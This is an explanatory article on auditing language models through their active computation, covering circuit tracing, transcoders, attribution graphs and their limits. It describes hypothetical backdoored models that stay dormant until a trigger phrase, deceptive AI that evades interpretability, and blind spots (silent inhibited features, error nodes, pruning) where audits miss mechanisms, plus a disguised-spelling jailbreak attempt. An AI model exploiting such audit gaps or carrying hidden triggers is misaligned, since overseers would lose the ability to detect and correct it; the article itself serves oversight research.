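# Whether auditing only the active computation on an input is enough to oversee an AI model

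## What an audit of active computation is asked to show

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules the network ends up following, and its billions of internal numbers come without labels. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from those numbers how a model arrives at its outputs. In one kind of audit, they find the parts of the model that were active on a single prompt and infer from them why the model answered as it did. This audit ignores the inactive parts, and whether that is acceptable depends on how these models compute and on what the audit is for.

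### Layers, activations and weights

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each token position as having a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that stream and adds its result back in. Later work has largely kept this description.

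A layer has two blocks. The attention block has several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions.

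Since each block only adds to the stream, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, can write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum (leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation):

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, and the other terms are what the attention and MLP blocks added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one block or neuron contributed to a score, although an early block also contributes indirectly by changing the input of later blocks.

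A model's weights are the entries of its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the values the model computes from a particular prompt, so they vary with the prompt. An audit of active computation examines the activations on one prompt, while the weights determine what the model could do on any prompt.

### From neurons to features

A list of active neurons, the obvious units to inspect, can be hard to interpret in a language model because most of the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. Some image models have neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models.

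Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets a direction in the space of activations and those directions are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. They called this superposition and built tiny networks to demonstrate it. Each network received a list $x$ of artificial concept values, had to squeeze it through a smaller number of dimensions, and then had to recover the list:

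$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With five concepts and two dimensions, a network whose concepts were nearly always present kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the concepts became rarer, the network stored more of them. Storing more concepts causes interference, because one concept's direction slightly triggers its neighbours, but rare concepts seldom appear together and the ReLU filters out small amounts of noise. Language has many rare concepts. For example, models know of people whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million.

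All of this is well supported for the toy networks. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, a researcher should look for directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds them by approximating an activation vector as $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ is a large dictionary of directions and $z$, whose entries are nearly all zero, gives how much of each to use. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted many interpretable directions this way from a one-layer transformer, and by mid-2024 researchers were doing it in models with billions of parameters. A transcoder applies the same idea to an MLP block, reproducing the block's output from a few active entries.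 A feature is a direction or unit that such a method singles out and that tends to correspond to a recognisable concept or operation. It is active on an input when its value on that input is above zero.

The dictionaries may be less necessary for getting a short list than this history suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that one or two hundred plain MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, were enough to control whether the model matched a verb to its subject. That list is about as short as the ones sparse autoencoders give.

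### Judging a decision and clearing a model

Suppose a company uses a model to review changes to its software, and the model approves one. The company may want to know whether this approval was sound, meaning that it rested on the code and the test results rather than on the name of the programmer who sent the change. Checking this is a per-decision audit, which produces an input-local explanation, an account of what the model computed on this input only. The company may also want to know whether the model will approve dangerous code that nobody has written yet, which requires a whole-model audit.

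*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) rates predicting a system's behaviour in advance as both harder and more desirable than monitoring it. The essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes a similar distinction between evaluation and monitoring, and doubts that foreseeable methods will do either with high reliability for systems far smarter than people.

Clearing a model means showing that something is absent. Behavioural tests are poor at this because they can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Elhage and colleagues suggested listing every feature a model has, since a complete inventory could show that certain circuits, meaning sets of parts that jointly produce a behaviour, do not exist in it. This approach is called enumerative safety. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a model whose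 inventory held no mechanism relating to bioweapons could probably not tell anyone how to make them. Deception is harder to rule out this way, because a model that represents the world must also represent deceit. A useful audit would instead show that the features for deceit play no part in particular circuits.

A list of what was active on one prompt is much smaller than an inventory of the whole model. One question in the discussion around *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* was whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would rule out a hidden circuit for deception. One participant knew of no explanation that covered more than roughly 20 to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed. These are rough guesses from 2025, but they convey how far off a full inventory was.

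Even an audit limited to active computation can require more than existing methods provide. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produced one specific token. A code review with written reasons may contain hundreds of tokens, so someone has to choose which ones mattered to the decision.

### Why a short list might be enough

The argument for reading only the active parts is at bottom arithmetic. Take a neuron with input weights $w_{in}$, output weights $w_{out}$ and an offset $b$. What it adds to the residual stream is

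$$w_{out} \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{in} \cdot h + b)$$

When the bracket is zero or less, the whole term is zero, and every later number in the network is the same as it would be without that neuron. Weights also have no effect if they respond only to directions in which the current activation has no component. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, base their method on both cases. They assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not equally, since otherwise it would have no separable parts to find. For any one input, it should then be possible to identify the subset of parameters that is necessary and sufficient for the output.

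If only the active parts of a model contribute to its output on a given input, a reviewer who has read those parts has read everything that produced the output. The rest of the model may contain alarming things, but they would have contributed nothing to this output.

The argument fully holds only if idle neurons output exactly zero. Llama 3, for example, uses a smoother function instead of ReLU, and it almost never returns exactly zero. In such a model, "idle" has to mean "small enough to ignore", and many small contributions can add up.

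Researchers can put a proposed list to the test. Arora and colleagues use two standard measures, both built on ablation, which means switching off or overwriting part of a model to see what changes. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits. Write $M$ for the intact model, $C$ for the model with everything outside the circuit overwritten by its average value over a dataset, and $\varnothing$ for the model with every part overwritten. Then

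$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

with each $m$ averaged over the test sentences. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does the whole job. Completeness turns the experiment round and overwrites the circuit while leaving the rest; here the ideal score is 0, because nothing of the behaviour should survive. Together the two measures give "sufficient" and "necessary" a meaning that an experiment can check.

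They are averages over many similar sentences, though, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites evidence that a circuit can fit a task well on average but fit individual inputs badly. Someone judging a single decision therefore has reason to trace the input behind it rather than rely on a circuit for the task.

Another attraction of the per-decision approach is that it doesn't require auditors to find mechanisms while they are dormant. For example, the code-reviewing model might have a backdoor that makes it approve any change whose comments contain a certain phrase. If no test contains the phrase, the backdoor stays inactive throughout testing, and a whole-model audit would have to find it in that state. An audit that runs on every input in deployment could find it when the phrase appears, because the backdoor has to become active to affect the approval.

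Mechanistic anomaly detection is a research programme that aims to detect when a model produces an output for an abnormal reason. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a thought experiment about a model that predicts camera images of a vault with a diamond inside. Researchers first use cases in which nobody has tampered with the cameras to find the normal reason why the predicted images show the diamond in place. They then test whether that reason still applies on each new input. They don't need to guess beforehand what might trigger abnormal behaviour, or fully understand the model's reasoning. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested the idea on language models with deliberately implanted quirks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) report a detector that picks up both backdoors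 and adversarial inputs, and can distinguish between several anomalous mechanisms in one model.

This advantage holds only if the audit covers every input and finishes before the approval takes effect. The audit must also recognise the mechanism when it appears, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that current dictionary methods identify "active latents, but not active mechanisms" (a latent is a feature). Mechanisms are in the weights. An alarm triggered only by unfamiliar features could miss familiar ones that the model combines in an unfamiliar way.

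### Three claims that can fail separately

Someone who relies on a clean audit of active features is relying on up to three claims:

- The listed features are all of the active computation.
- Absences do not matter.
- A clean result on this input says something about other inputs.

An audit of a single decision requires the list to be complete and absences to be harmless. Clearing a model based on such audits also requires the third claim. Auditing every deployed input effectively removes the need for that claim.

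The argument shows that a sufficient set of parts exists inside the model, but a reviewer works from a list produced by a tool, which may have missed some of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced the attribution graphs now in wide use, calls its circuits only a partial description of the model's computation. Several computations can also produce a behaviour jointly, so even after finding a real one, a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the list is complete.

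The claim about absences fails in a less obvious way. The method of Ameisen and colleagues is convenient because it shows only about a hundred active features per token, out of tens of millions. They write that this convenience relies on "a key assumption – that only active features are involved", but that "this need not be the case!" In the companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" features.

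A list of active features can be enough to recompute a model's output without being enough to explain it. Suppose the code reviewer's active features give "approve" a score of 3. A feature for "security hole" would subtract 5 if it were on, but another feature is holding it at zero. Because a silent feature adds zero, the active features reproduce the score of 3 exactly, and every entry on the list is correct. But an auditor who wants to know why a dangerous change got through needs to know why the warning stayed off, and an attribution graph doesn't show this by default because it displays only active features.

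In image models too, concepts missing from a picture can causally affect the prediction, according to *What is Missing?* (2026). Standard attribution on that picture reveals inhibitory effects only for concepts that are in it. The paper therefore also computes attributions for the predicted class on pictures of other classes, where the missing concept does appear, so evidence of its effect comes from outside the input under review.

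In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered a local approach, which describes a network only on a narrow slice of inputs, and thought it unlikely to be enough. In their toy networks, concepts that occur together tended to get directions at right angles, so a narrow slice of inputs can have a simple description. But they argued that statements about safety need accounts that hold over the full range of inputs and beyond it. Braun and colleagues raise a related difficulty with methods such as transcoders, which approximate a network's layers with simpler functions. It is hard to predict from these approximations how the model will perform on a different kind of input.

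A clean audit still gives the auditor information about the model's reasons, which a behavioural test does not provide. If the same features play the same role on similar prompts, the auditor also learns something about those prompts. But the backdoored code reviewer would pass every audit until the phrase turned up, and each of those audits would be correct. Auditing ten thousand inputs from a behavioural test would still leave unexamined every input that the test left out.

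## How an attribution graph is built

A reviewer who wants to know why a model approved a code change needs to know which of the active features affected the approval, and through which steps. Circuit tracing is a procedure for finding this out. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt. The nodes are mainly active features, and the weighted arrows, or edges, show how much each node contributed to later ones and to the output.

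Most current tools follow the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues published in March 2025. They applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, and to 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. The procedure is to train a readable substitute for the model's MLP blocks, adjust it to match the model on one prompt, calculate the graph's edges and discard the weak ones.

### Training a readable substitute

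The MLP blocks make it hard to trace how one feature affects another. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so doubling a block's input does not generally double its output, and no single number can measure how strongly an early feature affects a later one through the block. A transcoder avoids this problem by using a few active features to predict the block's output from its input. A sparse autoencoder is less suitable because it describes the activations at one place in the model, not the computation between two places.

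Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ for one token position. The feature activations at that layer are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell \, x^\ell)$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^\ell$ is one feature's direction. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of that row with $x^\ell$, which measures how far the stream points in that direction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines JumpReLU as a function that leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training sets a separate threshold for each feature.

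The decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ then turn the active features into an estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} \, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 3, for instance, has one output vector for layer 3, another for layer 4, and so on to the end of the model.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true MLP output $y^\ell$, added up over layers:

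$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2$$

The sparsity loss penalises active features:

$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert \cdot a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $\lVert W_{dec,i}^\ell \rVert$ is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of feature $i$'s output vectors, and the researchers choose the constants $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features, and it increases little when an already strongly active feature gets stronger. Without the length factor, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the output vectors to compensate.

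The largest dictionaries had 10 million features for 18L and 30 million for Haiku. On average, 88 features were active at each token position in 18L and 235 in Haiku, which is fewer than one in 100,000 for both models.

These figures partly reflect the researchers' choice to aim for averages in the low hundreds, which had given interpretable graphs in early trials. The length of the list therefore depends on the sparsity penalty as well as on how the model computes, and a weaker penalty would have given a longer list for the same prompt.

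Researchers train a transcoder once per model and can then reuse it on any prompt. For Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version and 5 million features, they estimate about 3,800 hours.

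### Matching the model on one prompt

Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention blocks. Ameisen and colleagues tested the best replacement model for 18L on tokens that 18L predicted correctly but without great confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched 18L's in half the cases. A small error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can grow from layer to layer.

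That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular output, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between the transcoder's estimate and the true MLP output at every layer and token position. They add each difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much each head takes from each earlier token) and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run.

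The local replacement model now gives exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt. The error terms make up any difference, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

The freezing makes the local model linear between one feature and the next, meaning it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds.

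### Calculating the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate next tokens. A feature that is active at two token positions gets two nodes. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open version of the method, the circuit-tracer library. The library includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability.

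The weight of the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^T J_{\ell \to \ell_t} \, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The first factor in the sum is the vector that $s$ adds to the stream at layer $\ell$, and the last is the direction $t$ responds to. The Jacobian matrix $J$ describes how a vector changes as it travels from the source's layer and token position to the target's. It is a sum over all routes through the frozen model. At each step, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and the head's matrix. The virtual weight is large when the vector that arrives points in the direction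 the target responds to.

$J$ excludes routes through other MLP blocks because an effect that passes through a third feature appears in the graph as two edges, one into that feature and one out of it.

Because everything between features is linear, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation $h_t$:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph gives more than a set of importance scores, because the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. If the pre-activation is 4, the edges sum to 4, though some of them may come from error nodes. A silent feature has no outgoing edges, since its activation $a_s$ is zero.

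The software makes one backward pass through the model for each target in turn, which gives the edges to that target from all earlier nodes. The computation and time required therefore grow in proportion to the number of active features, so longer prompts take longer to process.

### A four-node graph

In an invented example, the code-reviewing model has just read the word "passed" in a test report, and "approve" is a candidate for its next token. The graph consists of the token "passed" (T), a feature for successful tests (F), a later feature for changes that are safe to merge (G), and the output (Y), which is the logit of "approve". Both features have a threshold of 1.5, and the token is assigned an activation of 1. The transcoder makes no errors in this example.

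| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Edge weight | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T → F | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| T → G | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| F → G | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| F → Y | 4 | −0.25 | −1 | 0.25 |
| G → Y | 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |

The only edge into F has a weight of 4, so F's pre-activation is 4. That is above 1.5, so F's activation is also 4. G receives 1 from the token and 3 from F, for a total of 4. The output receives 3 from G and −1 from F, so the logit of "approve" is 2.

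F thus lowers the logit slightly through its direct edge and raises it by activating G. Someone who looked only at direct edges would conclude that evidence of successful tests counted against approval.

### Influence and pruning

In a real graph, effects travel along a huge number of paths, so Ameisen and colleagues calculate a score for each node that takes all of them into account. They replace every edge weight by its absolute value and divide it by the total going into the same target, which gives the shares in the last column of the table. Arranged with one row per target and one column per source, these shares form the normalised unsigned adjacency matrix, also written $A$. With the nodes in the order T, F, G, Y, the example gives

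$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A$ holds the paths of one step, $A^2$ those of two steps, and so on, so the total over all paths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards through the model.

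The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the output. G has only a direct path, with strength 0.75. F has a direct path of 0.25 and a path through G of 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, which add up to 0.8125. T's influence is 1, since every path in this graph begins there. When a graph has several candidate next tokens, a node's influence is averaged over them, weighted by their probabilities.

Influence measures the strength of a node's effect but not its direction. F's edge of −1 adds as much to its score as an edge of +1 would, so a reviewer has to check the signed edges to find out whether F helped or hindered approval.

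To prune the graph, the algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and keeps the top edges until they account for about 98% of the total score. In the example, the edge from T to G has the lowest score, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. That is about 7% of the total for all edges, so a 98% threshold would keep it but a 90% threshold would drop it.

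Real graphs need this pruning because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default settings typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary, and the choice strongly affects what a reviewer sees. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default of 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The completeness score, which measures how much of the computation the features account for, fell from 0.87 for the largest graph to 0.58 for the smallest.

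Training a sparser transcoder also makes the graph smaller. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations, replicated and extended the method. They compared sparser training with pruning on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and found that combining the two worked best. They recommend training the transcoder to have five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

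### The acronym example

Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with an example in which the model 18L completes an acronym. They gave it the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The organisation is made up, so the model cannot have memorised the answer.

To read a graph, a person first has to label its features. The researchers did this by looking at text on which each feature was strongly active and at the tokens it made more likely. Features in early layers tended to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tended to promote particular outputs. Features in between were more abstract and took more work to label.

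They then grouped features that had the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". For example, three features were active on the word "Digital" and responded to it in different letter cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered on this prompt, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

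The simplified graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any other letter. These in turn activate features for "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of "DAG". Other features represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym that already has its N.

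The word "National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The method holds these attention patterns fixed, so it does not explain them.

### Testing a graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a set of hypotheses and test them on the original model. They change the activation of some features, replace the old output in the model with the changed one, and check whether later features and the next token change as the graph predicts.

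Features in a cross-layer transcoder contribute at many layers, which complicates intervening on them. If a researcher added the change at every layer, the model's response to the change at layer 2 might already include part of what the researcher then adds at layer 3, and that part would be counted twice. In constrained patching, researchers calculate the modified MLP outputs once, hold them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and let the model run normally after that range. In iterative patching, they recalculate the features within the range so that those features can also respond to the change, but errors can accumulate.

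In the acronym case, the researchers set the features of one supernode at a time to the negative of their original values. As expected from the graph, suppressing the features for a word suppressed those for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". In the graph, the features that carry the effect of "Analytics" to the output are in layer 13 and beyond, so the researchers expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink if they also held later layers fixed.

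Some of the predicted effects required a stronger intervention. Suppressing the "say _A" supernode at the usual strength barely changed the output, and an effect appeared only at five times that strength. This supernode contains one feature, whereas "say D_" contains six.

Several details limit what a successful test proves:

- The researchers often had to set features to negative values, not just to zero, to change the prediction. They suspect that the features capture only part of each mechanism.
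- For each supernode, they reported the range of layers at which suppression had the largest effect on the output.
- Direct effects between two features are nearly certain to appear, because the test uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The informative part is whether the effect continues to further features and to the output.

Thresholds are one reason these later effects can differ from the effects calculated from the edges. If a researcher switches off F in the four-node graph, then by subtraction G should fall from 4 to 1 and the logit from 2 to 0.75. But a pre-activation of 1 is below G's threshold of 1.5, so G switches off and the logit falls to 0.

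Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring how much the features downstream of it changed. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. That is good enough for choosing which features to test, but individual edges could still be wrong.

Hanna and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B by swapping features between two prompts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 44%, and the graph contained features for Texas. A prompt about Oakland produced features for California. In the Dallas prompt, the researchers then multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their values in the Oakland prompt. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. This is evidence that, as the graph indicates, the model works out the state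 as a step toward naming the capital. The multipliers were large, though, so the test does not show that the features account for the whole step at their normal strength.

### Choosing other units

Cross-layer transcoders are one possible unit, and Ameisen and colleagues expect better ones to replace them. The alternatives differ in how much training they need, how long and readable their graphs are, and how closely they match the original model.

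A per-layer transcoder reproduces only its own layer's MLP output, so the sum over layers in the edge formula reduces to a single term. It takes less compute because each feature has only one output vector. But when a model keeps strengthening the same concept from layer to layer, a per-layer transcoder shows a new feature at every step. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, where the cross-layer version used only features in layer 1. The average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones.

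The shorter path is easier to read but may not match what the model does. In the Copenhagen case, the per-layer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another in turn, and the cross-layer graph omitted this. If the original model also works that way, the cross-layer graph gets the steps wrong. Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally balanced sparsity and coverage better, even with equal numbers of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

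Sparse feature circuits are an older approach, which Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built from sparse autoencoders. They attach autoencoders to the attention blocks, the MLP blocks and the residual stream, and keep the autoencoders' errors as nodes. They usually start from pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a number $m$ that expresses the model's preference between two answers. The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect, meaning the change in $m$ when the node takes the value it has on the other input. Testing each node separately would be slow, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

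$$\widehat{IE}(a) = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

Here $a_{clean}$ is the node's value on the original input and $a_{patch}$ is its value on the other input. Marks and colleagues average the gradient over ten points between these values to improve accuracy. They then average the effects over many pairs of inputs and keep the nodes and edges whose average effect is above a threshold.

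The result usually describes a task rather than a single decision. The method also works on a single input if $a_{patch}$ is set to zero, but its edges are then estimates even within the simplified model. Transcoder graphs give exact edges for the local replacement model because freezing makes everything between features linear.

Marks and colleagues found that features gave far smaller circuits than neurons. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, about 100 nodes explained most of the verb-agreement behaviour, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. Marks and colleagues warn that the comparison is unfair because the feature circuits included error nodes. Each error node is a whole vector, so it can carry far more information than a neuron.

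Arora and colleagues later traced the gap to two choices. Earlier work had defined "neurons" as the coordinates of the MLP block's output. Defining them as the values between the block's two matrix multiplications made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Switching to a different attribution method, RelP, removed the rest of the gap. RelP treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a constant, fixed at its value on the current input, and multiplies each neuron's activation by the resulting gradient. These two changes made their short neuron lists for verb agreement possible.

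Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes. Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas test with neurons and found a circuit of 257. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, much like those found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases.

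Ameisen and colleagues reported that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but in their comparison they set all weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the obvious test, running the same tracing algorithm on ordinary neurons. Their results on short lists are convincing for the simple tasks they tried. But the human raters whom Marks and colleagues recruited found sparse autoencoder features significantly more interpretable than neurons, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. An auditor can use readable units that miss some of the computation, or units that belong to the model but are harder to label. Braun and colleagues pursue a third option, building graphs from components of the weights.

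The audit that takes the least compute uses no graph. The auditor runs one dictionary on the prompt and reads the list of active features. Hanna and colleagues point out that many active features have no causal effect on the output, and that the ones that do are usually spread over many layers. Activation strength is not a good guide to a feature's effect either. Ameisen and colleagues compared three ways of predicting how much removing a feature would change the output. Influence was the best predictor, followed by the direct edge to the output and then activation.

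In the code-review case, a feature for the programmer's name would probably be active whenever the name appears in the prompt, so the list of active features would include it for both sound and unsound approvals. The reviewer needs to know whether there is a strong path from that feature to "approve", which a graph could show.

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model calculated 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. This limit applies whichever units the researcher chooses.

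### Open tools

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced the release of circuit-tracer, a library that loads a model with its transcoders, calculates and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and runs interventions. It works on models of up to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, offers the same functions for two smaller models without programming. Lindsey and colleagues reported that its users had made more than 7,000 graphs. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library called Attribute.

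Researchers have used circuit-tracer beyond the original case studies. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses it to trace the features behind linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapts the per-layer method to models that process images as well as text.

The availability of transcoders limits which models outsiders can examine. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released a set for the whole Gemma 3 family, up to 27 billion parameters. But the set, trained by McDougall and colleagues, includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers.

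In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that lets other groups train their own cross-layer transcoders. They trained one with about a million features for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Compression reduced the storage needed for the training run's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

Tan, Kabir and colleagues say in *Circuit Oracle* that experts still need hours to get a safety-relevant finding out of an attribution graph. Their system uses AI agents that follow the graph's edges to answer questions such as whether a prediction relies on spurious features.

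*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead automates the grouping and labelling. The software groups neurons that respond to the same parts of the input and have similar effects on the output, and a language model then describes each group. Each description is scored by how well a second model can use it to predict where in the text the group gets its input and which next tokens the group promotes. On the state-capital task, the automatic descriptions predicted the inputs about as well as human ones (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78) and predicted the effects on the output better (0.81 against 0.65).

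## What the graph leaves out: reconstruction error, attention and pruned nodes

If the graph for the code reviewer's approval contains no path from the programmer's name to "approve", the name may have had no effect. The path could also be missing because the transcoder failed to reproduce what the model did with the name, because the name mattered only by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, or because pruning removed the path. Researchers can measure some of these omissions, and since 2025 they have partly fixed the one involving attention.

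### Reconstruction error

A transcoder never reproduces the MLP outputs exactly. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest 18L dictionary and 21.7% for the largest one they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because of such errors, the 18L replacement model matched the original model's top token only half the time. The graph for a single prompt represents these errors as error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

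An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reviewer who traces a path back to one cannot follow it any further. Ameisen and colleagues call the unobserved mechanisms "dark matter". They think one cause is that their dictionaries are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know.

On an unusual prompt, error nodes can make up most of the part of the graph that an auditor needs. In one test, researchers asked Haiku for an office macro that would find and steal passwords, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and random capitals. Haiku refused, and features related to refusal were active just before its reply. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated those features. This did not surprise them, because the prompt was so unlike typical text. It is still a serious gap for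 an auditor, since people who try to get harmful output from a model often write strange prompts on purpose.

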